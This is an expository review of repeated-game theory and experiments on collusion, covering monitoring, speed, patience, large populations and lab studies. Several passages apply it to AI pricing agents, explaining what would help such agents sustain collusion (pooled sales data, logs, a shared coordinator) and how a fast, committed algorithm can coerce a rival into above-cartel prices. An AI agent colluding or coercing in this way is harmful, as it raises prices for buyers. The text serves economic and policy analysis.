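There are other ways to sustain collusion. If each firm has just enough capacity to supply the monopoly output, the two can take turns as the only producer. The active firm can't secretly produce more, so the price is a signal only of the idle firm's output, and payments between the firms can sustain full collusion. Firms could also sign contracts that make them pay large sums to an outsider when the price is low. If these sums are unlimited, the firms can collude however short the rounds are, but if their wealth limits what they can pay, collusion collapses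 as the rounds shrink.

### Which kinds of signal survive speed

*The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) extends the analysis to two-player games in general. It divides information into a continuous stream, in which each moment adds very little, and sudden events. When players act very often, they can use the continuous stream only to shift future payoffs from one player to the other, while they can also use sudden events to trigger punishments that hurt both.

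In their example, two partners each get 2 if both work and 0 if neither does. If only one works, that partner gets −1 and the other gets 4. Three businesses have these same expected payoffs and differ only in their signals.

- **Many small customers.** Revenue arrives as a continuous stream. The partners can't keep both of them working, because a weak stream doesn't show who slacked. The most they can earn together is 3, by taking turns to work, with the revenue determining whose turn lasts longer.
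- **A few large clients.** Each contract won is good news. The joint maximum is again 3.
- **A steady contract with occasional costly failures.** Each failure is bad news. Both partners can keep working if each failure costs them 2/3 of a unit of future payoff. Failures arrive at a rate of 0.25 even when both work, so each partner loses 1/6 on average and the pair earns about 3.67 out of a possible 4.

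These figures are upper limits for fast players, who get close to them only if they are also patient.

When one side of the relationship keeps changing, the players can no longer shift payoffs between themselves. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) studies a long-lived player, such as a shop, that faces a series of customers who each buy once. The only way to discipline the shop is for later customers to stay away. As rounds get shorter, sudden bad news still supports some cooperation, but sudden good news supports none, and neither does a continuous stream of information if cheating changes only its average.

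The last result changes if cheating also makes the stream more volatile. Very patient players can then get close to full cooperation, because extreme movements point strongly to cheating, and even a small increase in volatility is enough. Fudenberg and Levine therefore call the case in which actions change only the average a knife-edge. This limits how far the collapse in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's cartel generalises, since their model assumes that overproduction leaves the noise unchanged.

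How much information the players combine before they act also matters. *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* points out that sales and prices look continuous only over longer periods. A player that checks often enough sees at most one transaction per round. If a shop's rival may be secretly undercutting it, each sale the shop makes is good news, because undercutting makes its sales rarer. A pricing agent that reacts every second to whether it has just made a sale is therefore close to the worst case in the table above.

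### A limit that covers all of these cases

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a single bound for noisy signals of almost any kind. In any equilibrium,

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is what a player would gain per round by cheating, averaged over the whole course of play. The payoff variance measures how much that player's payoff varies from round to round and across the possible courses of play. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. For each possible signal, the change in probability is divided by the signal's probability under the agreement, then squared. Detectability is the average of these squares, weighted by the signals' probabilities under the agreement. It is zero if cheating doesn't change the probability of any signal.

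The bound follows from the need to deter cheating. A player's expected future payoff must be lower after signals that cheating makes more likely, and the harder cheating is to detect, the more this payoff must vary with the signals. But variation in expected payoffs must eventually show up as differences in what the player actually earns, and the variance of those differences is limited. An impatient player gives little weight to differences that arrive late, which is why δ/(1 − δ) appears.

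Earlier bounds of this kind grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), without the square root. They were based on incentives at a single moment, which players can make very strong by staking much of the future on that moment. Doing so leaves less to stake at other moments, so Sugaya and Wolitzky get a tighter bound by averaging over the whole game.

The bound holds whether signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately tells each player what to do. Agents therefore can't escape it by handing their existing data to a shared coordinator. The bound does not apply to perfect monitoring, where some signals would prove that a player had cheated.

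The effect of speed depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. If the ratio is very small, the players can do little better than in a single round. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse, that if the ratio is large enough, the players can sustain nearly every outcome that all of them prefer to the one-round equilibrium. The converse assumes that signals are public, that each player's action has a separate signal, and that no signal is extremely rare.

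Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. After each round, both players see a noisy public signal of what each of them did. The table assumes that the information in these signals accumulates at a steady rate over the year, so an hourly signal is less reliable than a daily one.

| | Daily rounds | Hourly rounds |
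| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a signal is correct | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| Detectability per round | 0.00209 | 0.000087 |
| 1 − δ, one-year relationship | 0.00287 | 0.00012 |
| Ratio, one-year relationship | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 − δ, ten-year relationship | 0.00041 | 0.000017 |
| Ratio, ten-year relationship | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Moving from daily to hourly rounds divides both detectability and 1 − δ by about 24, so the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ stays about the same. Lowering r + h from 1.05 to 0.15 multiplies that ratio by seven. When rounds are short, the players' average payoff in this game can't exceed 1 − 1/(5 × ratio). With either daily or hourly rounds, this limit is about 0.72 for the one-year pair and 0.96 for the ten-year pair.

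These are only upper limits. For an average payoff of 0.9, the ratio must be at least 2, but Sugaya and Wolitzky can prove that 0.9 is attainable only once the ratio reaches about 340. In between, the details of the signals decide. In the cartel that watches the market price, faster decisions also leave the ratio roughly unchanged, yet collusion disappears, because the price does not show who overproduced. (A noisy total gives even less information about each player when there are many of them, which the next section takes up.)

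Speed could help a great deal if faster rounds brought more information. If each hourly signal were as reliable as the daily one, the one-year pair's ratio would rise from 0.73 to about 17, even though every signal would still be noisy.

### When nobody knows the exact discount factor

An agreement that asks players to randomise usually needs later payoffs that fit the exact δ. Under perfect monitoring, a folk theorem still holds when agreements must work at every sufficiently high δ (see the previous section). *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* finds that, with noisy public signals and no shared coin toss, this requirement rules out almost all randomising, except where the players play a one-round equilibrium. The loss is small in the paper's example, where randomising would have raised the best equal payoff only from 1 to about 1.04. A large range of agreements survives if one player's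 cheating affects the signals differently from another's.

The effect is much more severe when each player sees only its own private signal. If the noise in the two players' signals is independent, the only outcome they can sustain in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. A player can't tell from its own signals whether the other has seen something suspicious and is about to punish. It therefore has no reason to do its part in rewarding or punishing unless it is indifferent between the two, which again requires an exact δ.

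This result is relevant to firms that see only their own sales and don't know how long their rivalry will last. But it requires the firms' signals to be independent, so it doesn't strictly apply to real firms, which usually share some of the noise. For example, a cold week reduces everyone's ice-cream sales.

### Collecting evidence before punishing

Capitaine and colleagues design two versions of the test-then-punish strategy described earlier, in which players see every action but have to judge whether the others are randomising as agreed. The first version keeps a running score of the evidence against each player. If the player is honest, the score's expected value never exceeds its starting value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, even if the game goes on for ever. This limits mistaken punishment, but the proof covers only cheats who depart from the agreement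 in the same way in every round. The second version tests the actions in batches of fixed size. It deters any pattern of cheating and makes the threats credible, except after some unlikely histories, but it lacks the first version's guarantee against mistaken punishment over the whole game.

Cooperation requires more patience when cheating takes longer to detect. If a test takes τ rounds on average to catch a cheat, δ^τ replaces δ in the condition for cooperation. In calendar time, δ^τ equals exp(−(r + h) × detection time). Under perfect monitoring, the one-year pair could cooperate if it moved at least every 7.9 months. If the pair relies on a test instead, and we ignore false alarms, the test must catch a cheat within about 7.9 months, however often the pair moves.

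In this model, faster rounds shorten the time detection takes, because every round produces a new visible action. A test that needs 200 observations takes 200 days with daily rounds and about eight days with hourly ones. A firm that infers its rival's conduct from the market price doesn't get this benefit, because deciding more often doesn't give it more information from the market.

### When speed helps AI agents

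For AI agents, the effect of speed depends on whether acting faster produces more evidence about the other agents or only divides the same evidence into smaller pieces.

Posted prices are the clearest case where speed helps. If every seller's price is on a public page, software can read each change directly and respond within seconds, and the results for perfect monitoring apply. Logs of each agent's actions have the same effect if the agents can't falsify them and the logs cover everything relevant. A log of list prices, for example, would miss a private discount.

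Speed is much less help to colluding agents that have to infer a rival's secret discount from their own sales. Customers arrive at their own pace, so an agent that changes its price every second doesn't get more sales data to learn from. Such agents would probably collude better if their owners slowed them down or gave them monthly reports of each seller's sales, like those the lysine cartel used. A pricing service that pooled its clients' individual sales records could supply the same information, and would do more to help them collude than faster software would.

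## Theory when agents differ in patience or speed, or are many

The results so far mostly concern two players who discount the future equally and move equally often. AI agents will often differ in both respects. A program that reprices every few minutes may compete with a shopkeeper who changes prices once a week, and a company's negotiating agent may stay in service for years while each customer deals with it once. A single market may also contain thousands of agents.

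### Unequal patience

Grim trigger sustains an agreement only if each party's own effective discount factor δ meets the threshold, so whether the agreement holds depends on the least patient party. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player with a δ of 0.4 defects at once. A partner with a δ of 0.99 foresees this and defects too, and would do so even if it were more patient.

If the parties can choose how to divide the gains, they can sometimes keep an impatient party in by giving it more. Suppose one of the two firms that sell an identical product gets a share s of the joint profit in every round. Undercutting would give it the whole profit once and nothing afterwards, so it keeps to the agreement if s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or s ≥ 1 − δ. A firm with a δ of 0.4 needs 60 per cent of the profit, and a firm with a δ of 0.8 needs only 20 per cent. These two could collude on a 60–40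 split, though not on an equal one. Some split works whenever the two discount factors add up to at least 1.

Players with unequal patience can also gain by trading payoffs over time, as Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. The impatient player takes more at the start and the patient one takes more later, much as in a loan. Suppose firm A has a δ of 0.8 and firm B has a δ of 0.95. The table shows each firm's average share of the joint profit, with rounds weighted by that firm's own discount factor.

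| Plan | A's average | B's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split in every round | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A takes everything for four rounds, then B takes everything | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| A takes everything for three rounds, then 20 per cent | 0.59 | 0.69 |

If the firms were equally patient, their averages would always add up to 1. Here the second plan gives both firms well over half, but A wouldn't keep to it. From the fifth round on A gets nothing, so it has nothing to lose by undercutting B. To prevent this, B has to leave A 20 per cent in the later rounds, as in the third plan, which reduces B's gain.

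In this market, a more patient A would settle for a smaller share. In other games patience doesn't help. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma A exploits B for the first few rounds and B exploits A for ever after. A's average over the whole plan may be well above its floor of 1, but once the roles reverse, A gets 0 in every round when it could get 1 by defecting, and however patient it is, it has no later reward to wait for. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many trades fail in this way, so the folk theorem doesn't carry over in its usual form. Fujishige and Chen (2013) showed that a longer horizon generally widens the set of payoffs the players could reach by trading over time, leaving aside whether they would keep to the trade.

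Faster rounds push both agents' discount factors towards 1. When everyone sees every move, the less patient agent's impatience then no longer prevents an equal split. Shorter rounds don't change the gap between the two agents' yearly discount rates, so the possible gains from trading over time, which depend on that gap, remain.

### Unknown patience

An agent may not know how patient its counterpart is. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study this problem in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where the critical discount factor is 1/3. Each player either follows grim trigger or always defects. Cooperating in the first round costs a player one point, whatever the other does. If the other turns out to cooperate, it brings two extra points in every later round. When the other cooperates with probability p, it is therefore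 worth cooperating if

p × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

A player with a δ of 1/2 needs to think that cooperation is at least 50 per cent likely before trying it. The threshold falls to 17 per cent at a δ of 3/4 and to 0.5 per cent at 0.99. Agents that meet often can therefore risk cooperating with a stranger, because they lose only one short round if they guess wrong.

Two patient players may still fail to cooperate, because each must expect the other to cooperate, expect the other to expect cooperation, and so on. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player's discount factor δ is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and each knows only its own. In one equilibrium, every player with a δ of at least 1/2 cooperates, but in another, only players with a δ of 3/4 do. In the second equilibrium, a player with a δ of 1/2 expects cooperation with probability 1/3, which is too low for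 it to cooperate, so it defects, as the others expect. In a different example, a player with the highest discount factor is certain that the other has the lowest, so two very patient players never cooperate, although two moderately patient ones do.

Owners could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the objectives they set for their agents, if the other side can verify them. Otherwise the agents may have to use the opening rounds to signal their patience. Maor and Solan show that this signaling sometimes lets players cooperate later even though they could not have cooperated from the start.

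### A long-lived agent and a stream of people

Many AI agents will deal with each person only once. Such a person has no future dealings with the agent to protect, so they do what is best for them now, given what they expect the agent to do. Economists call these players myopic, though they may be far-sighted in other parts of their lives.

In each round of a standard example, a firm chooses high or low effort, and a new customer chooses between a high-end product and a basic one. Suppose a high-end sale earns the firm 1, high effort on it costs 0.5, and a basic sale with low effort earns nothing. Customers want the high-end product only if they think the chance of high effort is at least 50 per cent. If the firm could commit to high effort, every customer would choose the high-end product and the firm would earn 0.5 per round. Without that commitment, the firm is always tempted to choose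 low effort.

Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1989 that a sufficiently patient firm gets almost the full 0.5 in every equilibrium, as long as customers can see its past actions and think there is some chance, however small, that it is committed to high effort. Suppose customers put this chance at 1 per cent. A customer who declines the high-end product must think that high effort is no more than 50 per cent likely. If the firm then makes the effort anyway, the probability that it is committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. After this has happened six times, the probability is at least 64 per cent, so every later customer buys the high-end product. A firm that always makes the effort therefore loses at most six sales, which hardly matter if it is patient.

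Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, asked how the firm behaves once it has this guarantee. They found that it can earn the guaranteed profit without consistently making a high effort. In the example, there are equilibria in which it makes a high effort in only about a third of rounds. Roughly a third of customers then get the high-end product with high effort, a third get it with low effort, and a third buy the basic product. The firm earns about 0.5 per round, the same as if it always made a high effort, but the customers' average payoff, in Li and Pei's units, is 1/3 instead of 1.5.

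Customers get better treatment if they are harder to satisfy. If they bought the high-end product only when high effort was at least 80 per cent likely, the firm would have to exert high effort in at least two-thirds of rounds. Li and Pei suggest that a government could make customers this demanding by taxing the high-end product or subsidising the basic one. They also study an incumbent firm that builds a reputation for fighting new entrants with low prices. A small subsidy to entrants makes the incumbent fight more often in the equilibrium where it fights least, because entrants are now harder to deter. If the subsidy is large enough to make entry worthwhile even when the incumbent fights, the incumbent stops fighting.

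An AI agent that outlasts the people it deals with is in the firm's position. Its owner might profit from the agent's reputation for good service, or for never improving on its opening offer. In the second case, the people negotiating with the agent would lose from its patience without having agreed to anything.

The argument assumes that people can see how the agent treated others, which they usually can't if the dealings are private. It also assumes that the agent's character never changes, but an owner can replace software overnight. And reputations may not last if people observe the agent's actions imperfectly. Li and Pei cite a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that, in that case, people eventually learn whether the long-lived player is truly committed.

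### One fast seller and one slow one

A difference in speed can raise prices even when no firm threatens another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model firms that reprice at different frequencies. Their later work provides a convenient example, in which production is free and each of two firms sells

1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price.

If the firms set prices simultaneously, the competitive price is 1 and each earns 0.75. A cartel would charge 2, and each firm would earn 1.

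Now suppose one firm can react at once while the other has to hold its price for a week. The fast firm's best reply to a price of p is (2 + p)/3, so when the slow firm raises its price by three cents, the fast firm raises its own by one. The slow firm therefore loses fewer customers from a price rise than it would if its rival's price stayed the same. It charges 1.14, and the fast firm undercuts it at 1.05. Both earn more than before, and the fast firm gains more.

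Brown and MacKay calibrated a version of this model to five online retailers, whose hourly prices a later section describes. In the model, average prices are 5 per cent higher than under simultaneous pricing, and consumer surplus (the most buyers would have paid, minus what they did pay) is 4 per cent lower. Differences in speed may also persist, because each firm in the model would rather be faster or slower than its rival than match its speed. However, because firms earn more from competing than they would under simultaneous pricing, a return to competition is a milder punishment, which could make ordinary collusion harder to sustain.

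### Coercion by a fast seller

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025, since revised), Brown and MacKay let the fast firm also commit to a pricing rule. Two numbers describe the firm's technology in the model.

- **Speed advantage** is the fraction of the slow firm's period that is left after the fast firm has reacted. If the fast firm can reprice every 15 minutes and the slow one every hour, it is 3/4.
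- **Commitment** is the fast firm's discount factor multiplied by the chance that it has to leave its rule unchanged in the next period. It is close to 1 for a patient firm that hardly ever reprograms its software.

The slow firm maximises only its profit in the current period, so it would not keep to an ordinary cartel agreement.

The fast firm picks a target price for itself and another for its rival. It programs its software to charge the first price as long as the rival charges the second, and to switch to the best reply if the rival charges anything else. The rival complies if no other price would earn it more, given how the software would react. The fast firm chooses the most profitable pair of targets for itself among those the rival would comply with.

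| Fast firm's technology | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No speed advantage or commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant reaction only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| For comparison, a cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

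With both advantages, the fast firm can get its rival to charge 2.15, more than a cartel would. The rival earns 0.76 by complying. If the fast firm's price stayed at 1.93, the rival could cut its own to 1.31 and earn 1.29. But the fast firm's software reacts instantly, so the rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which also earns 0.76, and it gains nothing by leaving 2.15.

The fast firm needs commitment because it too could earn more in the short run by changing its price. When its rival charges 2.15, the fast firm could charge 1.38 and earn 1.44 in that period instead of 1.21. A rival that expected this would go back to charging 1.14.

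The fast firm earns 21 per cent more than its share of cartel profit, while the rival earns barely more than under competition. Buyers are worse off than under a cartel. One patient firm with fast software is enough to produce this outcome, even though its rival is impatient, because the retaliation comes within the one period the rival cares about.

A firm can also benefit from a less extreme advantage. If it is fully committed, it earns more than its share of cartel profit once its speed advantage exceeds about 0.5, and its rival's price rises above the cartel price once that advantage exceeds about 0.8. A fully committed firm that reacts instantly still keeps prices 18 per cent above the competitive level when it faces ten slow rivals. If the rival cares about the future, the coercive outcome remains an equilibrium, though no longer the only one.

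The rival doesn't need to know that it faces an algorithm. In the revised paper, Brown and MacKay simulate a rival that sees only its own prices and profits. It tries a price, checks whether its profit went up or down, and moves in the better direction. When two such learners face each other, they reach the competitive price in about 15 periods. The fast firm instead charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price, about 92 per cent if it can react instantly. Whenever the rival tries a lower price, the fast firm's price falls too, so the rival learns that price cuts don't raise its profit. Its most profitable price appears to be 1.73 instead of 1.

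In one simulation with a speed advantage of 0.7, the rival's price started below the competitive price and reached the fast firm's target after about 20 periods. Brown and MacKay ran more simulations from 1,000 starting prices for each setting, and the rival's price always reached the target. For every speed advantage, there was a learning rate at which this took fewer than ten periods on average. Random swings in demand made the path noisier but didn't change the average outcome. But the simple rule cannot push the rival's price above the cartel price.

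An online marketplace can decide how often its sellers may reprice. In the model, a marketplace that values buyers' surplus as much as sellers' profits gives no seller an advantage in speed or commitment. A marketplace that values only total profits gives one seller full commitment and a speed advantage of nearly 0.8. A marketplace that also sells its own products would want the fastest software for itself, unless it put substantial weight on keeping buyers happy.

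The model takes the difference in speed as given, but a coerced rival could buy faster software, and Brown and MacKay mention a possible arms race. The paper also does not show that coercion is common. MacKay told Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*, that the research did not look at which companies use it, though he thought it quite possible that it happens in several industries, such as online retail and petrol stations.

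### When both sellers choose algorithms

If both sellers have fast software, neither can react before the other, but each can still commit to a rule. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) studies two sellers who each use an algorithm to set their price in response to the other's. The algorithms react almost instantly, but the sellers can revise them only at random times, which come much less often. Before revising its algorithm, a seller can work out the other's by quickly trying out prices.

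Suppose sellers can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price. Each seller can then always charge one of them, match the other seller's price, or charge the opposite one. If seller A always charges the competitive price, B loses nothing by switching to matching, because both prices stay the same. When A next revises its algorithm, its best choice is to match too and start at the monopoly price, because B will match whatever A charges. Both sellers then stay at the monopoly price.

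For standard forms of demand, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome in this two-price version. With more prices, both sellers earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium, and at least one eventually earns at least close to half the monopoly profit. This rules out competitive pricing in every round, which is always an equilibrium of an ordinary repeated game.

Lamba and Zhuk's result covers only equilibria in which a seller's choice depends on the algorithms currently in place, not on the history of play. When they drop this restriction, many more equilibria appear, including some with conflict. The result also requires that each seller can easily decipher the other's algorithm. That is plausible for a simple matching rule, but much less so for a large language model that sets prices using all the input it has received that day.

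Pricing algorithms may not need a rule for retaliating to reach near-monopoly prices. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues found pairs of algorithms that contain no explicit threats, are in equilibrium with each other and still lead to such prices. They suggest the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such algorithms.

### Large populations

With more agents, it gets harder to tell what any one of them did. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a group that sees only whether anybody defected in each round. If nobody makes mistakes, this is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because the group detects every defection. But if there are 1,000 players and each defects by accident 1 per cent of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a defection, so a deliberate defection almost never changes what the group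 sees.

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the group's information by its channel capacity C, the most information that one round's signals can carry about what the N players did. They prove that if the information per player, C/N, is much smaller than 1 − δ, each player does roughly what would maximize their own payoff in a single round. The proof builds on their earlier bound on incentives under noisy monitoring.

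This condition is close to exact. Suppose an auditor publishes the actions of randomly chosen players each round, so that each player has a C/N chance of being audited. The group can then sustain nearly every outcome that all its members prefer to the one-round equilibrium, if C/N is large compared with (1 − δ) × log N.

In calendar time, this means comparing the gap between audits of the same agent with the agent's horizon, 1/(r + h). The earlier firms with a one-year relationship have a horizon of about 350 days. If a million such agents face 1,000 audits a day in total, each can expect an audit every 1,000 days, which is probably too rarely to deter cheating. With a ten-year relationship, the horizon is almost seven years, so an agent can expect two or three audits within it, which may still be too few. Faster rounds don't help if the number of audits per day stays the same.

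The group also has to punish agents individually. If it can only punish everybody at once, such as through a price war, the patience it needs, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with the number of players. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. It monitors each member's sales, and it can fine rule-breakers, impound their syrup and ultimately seize their farms.

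Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion with a tool from computer science. Differential privacy is a condition that programmers use to protect individuals in a database. Applied to a game, it means that no player can, by changing its action, change the probability of any event by more than a factor of e^ε plus a small amount γ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then in every round of any equilibrium, the most a player could gain by deviating in that round is

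δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

This is because a player's average future payoff also lies between 0 and 1, so a small change in what others see can change it only slightly. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of the whole future relative to the present round.

Suppose each firm chooses an output between 0 and 1, everyone sees the average output plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ is 0.99. With γ set at one in a million, Pai and colleagues' formulas limit the gain from deviating to about 0.37 with 10,000 firms and 0.004 with a million, so only the million firms are practically confined to one-round equilibria. The limit loosens quickly as δ rises. At a δ of 0.9999, the limit for a million firms is about 0.38. Large numbers therefore offer less protection against agents that interact very fast, unless each round's signal also becomes noisier.

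Large populations also tend to contain a few members that never cooperate. If each of 10,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of being like this, the group almost certainly includes some. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that such members can make cooperation impossible in a prisoner's dilemma where players meet at random and can't recognise one another. In follow-up work, they explain that cooperation can survive only if the group can punish defectors more severely than it punishes everyone else, because otherwise rational players do better by behaving like the defectors.

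These results make it unlikely that thousands of independent selling agents could sustain a cartel if each saw only a market-wide price. They would need a record of what each agent did, lasting identities and a way to punish agents individually. A marketplace or a shared software supplier could provide all three. The same applies to agreements that benefit people, such as one among thousands of agents to avoid overloading a shared computer network.

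There can also be fewer players than agents, because a thousand agents that serve one owner's objective count as a single player. The 2026 theorem assumes that players make mistakes independently, so it doesn't strictly cover thousands of copies of one model that all make the same mistake at once.

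## Laboratory experiments with people

Theory doesn't settle whether very fast reactions lead players to cooperate or only make cooperation possible. Friedman and Oprea tested this with students in a laboratory, partly because of a case in the airline industry. In the early 1990s, airlines began using a computerised system to change their fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier to keep fares high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

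Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of timing better than studies of an industry can, because experimenters set the payoffs and choose how quickly people can react. If they change only the timing and cooperation rises, the timing must be the cause. But the game includes only the players, who all gain when they cooperate. A high cooperation rate therefore shows that people can keep an agreement, but not whether such an agreement would harm outsiders. AI agents may also behave differently from people.

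### Faster reactions

In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then moved on to new partners. In the continuous version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, saw each other's switches almost at once, and earned points continuously. Another version divided the 60 seconds into eight rounds, and players learned what the other had done only when a round ended. In the one-shot version, only a single choice counted. A minute of play was worth the same in all three versions.

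Mutual cooperation always paid 10, and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. The temptation payoff T and the punishment payoff P varied. The table shows the median share of time that both players cooperated, once the students had some experience.

| Payoffs | Continuous | Eight rounds | One-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 14, P = 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| T = 18, P = 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| T = 14, P = 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
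| T = 18, P = 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In eight-round games, cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs and disappeared when mutual defection paid almost as much as mutual cooperation. In continuous play, the payoffs had little effect.

The students' reaction times explain why. The computer chose each player's first action at random, so three-quarters of pairs started without mutual cooperation. Nearly all of these pairs reached it, typically in about three seconds. One player would start cooperating and wait for the other to follow, which almost never cost more than a cent. Defecting earned equally little, because the other player usually retaliated after about 0.6 seconds. The students were also much more forgiving than grim trigger. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair resumed cooperating in 85 per cent of cases. Most cooperation lasted until the final three seconds.

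Friedman and Oprea then derived a formula from their theory of players who accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. If τ is the time it takes to react, as a share of the whole game, the predicted share of time spent cooperating is

1 − √2 × T/(10 − P) × τ.

They tested it in new sessions with T = 18 and P = 4, dividing the minute into between 2 and 60 rounds. The formula predicts no cooperation with two or four rounds, 47 per cent with eight, 72 per cent with 15, 86 per cent with 30 and 93 per cent with 60. The students' behaviour followed these predictions closely, so cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter. With one-second rounds, cooperation was close to its level in continuous play.

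This is good evidence that speed itself increases cooperation between people, at least when they see every move. It is weaker evidence for the particular theory, because Friedman and Oprea picked one class of near-equilibria that fitted their first results and acknowledge that many others exist. The one-second sessions show that cooperation doesn't depend on truly continuous time, because the students cooperated even with separate rounds and a known ending.

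### Known and unknown endings

Friedman and Oprea's students always knew when the game would end. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) compared known endings with random ones. Their 240 participants in Bologna, most of them students, each played 23 games against different partners and could switch actions about six times a second. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others could stop at any moment but averaged 20 or 60 seconds. Each second, mutual cooperation paid each player 1 and mutual defection paid 0, while a lone defector gained 2 and a lone cooperator lost 2.

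| Average share of time a player cooperated | Known ending | Random ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

In the long games, people cooperated no less when they knew when the game would end, and in the short games they cooperated more. Theory suggests the opposite, and Pedro Dal Bó found in 2005 that random endings produced more cooperation in short games with separate rounds.

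In Bologna, people learned to defect later as they gained experience. Pairs that had been cooperating stopped for good about 18 seconds before the end on average in the first six 60-second games, and about 7 seconds before the end in the last five. This was unexpected because in earlier experiments with separate rounds and a known ending, people had learned to defect sooner, as if they were slowly discovering backward induction.

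Short random games probably did worse because they are hard to learn from. A player who cooperated with a defector took about a second and a half to retaliate. If the game happened to end after two or three seconds, the defector came out ahead, and some players concluded that defecting was the better strategy. Bigoni and colleagues show that a simple model, in which people repeat whatever has earned them more so far, accounts for most of the differences between the treatments.

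They also ran games with exactly the same lengths as the short random ones, but told players the length in advance. Average cooperation was 57 per cent, and 78 per cent of players began by cooperating, compared with 66 per cent when the ending was random. Not knowing the length seems to have reduced cooperation more than the variation in length did.

Bigoni and colleagues suggest that their result could help explain why two English Channel ferry companies raised prices substantially as the opening of the Channel Tunnel approached, although their profitable rivalry was about to end. The economist who first described the case thought they did so because they had become less afraid of regulators, so the case is at most suggestive. Still, backward induction cannot be relied on to break up collusion between fast-moving sellers when an end date is announced.

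These results all depend on players seeing each other's actions perfectly. Bigoni and colleagues warn that noisy observation could limit or eliminate cooperation when players interact quickly, as it does in theoretical models of cartels whose members observe only the market price.

### The risk of cooperating alone

Many more experiments vary the chance of another round instead of the speed. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. In these experiments, players see every move, and the game continues after each round with a fixed, announced probability. This probability serves as the effective discount factor δ.

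People respond to this probability much more strongly once they have played a few games. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game. By their fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 per cent. Early experiments found only weak effects, probably because each participant played just one game under each set of conditions.

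The critical discount factor predicts part of this behaviour. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. When δ was high enough, 49 per cent did, so about half still defected.

The critical discount factor leaves out the risk of cooperating alone. It assumes that each player is sure the other will cooperate, so it takes no account of what a player loses if the other defects. Suppose instead that a player thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always to defect. As before, g is the gain from cheating divided by R − P. Let ℓ be the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, also divided by R − P. Cooperating is then the better choice if

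δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when it passes this test. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, g and ℓ are both 1, so the critical discount factor is 1/2 and the threshold for risk dominance is 2/3. If the payoff for cooperating with a defector were −2 instead of 0, the critical discount factor would still be 1/2, but the threshold for risk dominance would rise to 4/5.

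The table shows how well each bar separates experiments with a lot of cooperation from those with little.

| Players who cooperated in the first round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ below the critical discount factor | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ at or above it | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

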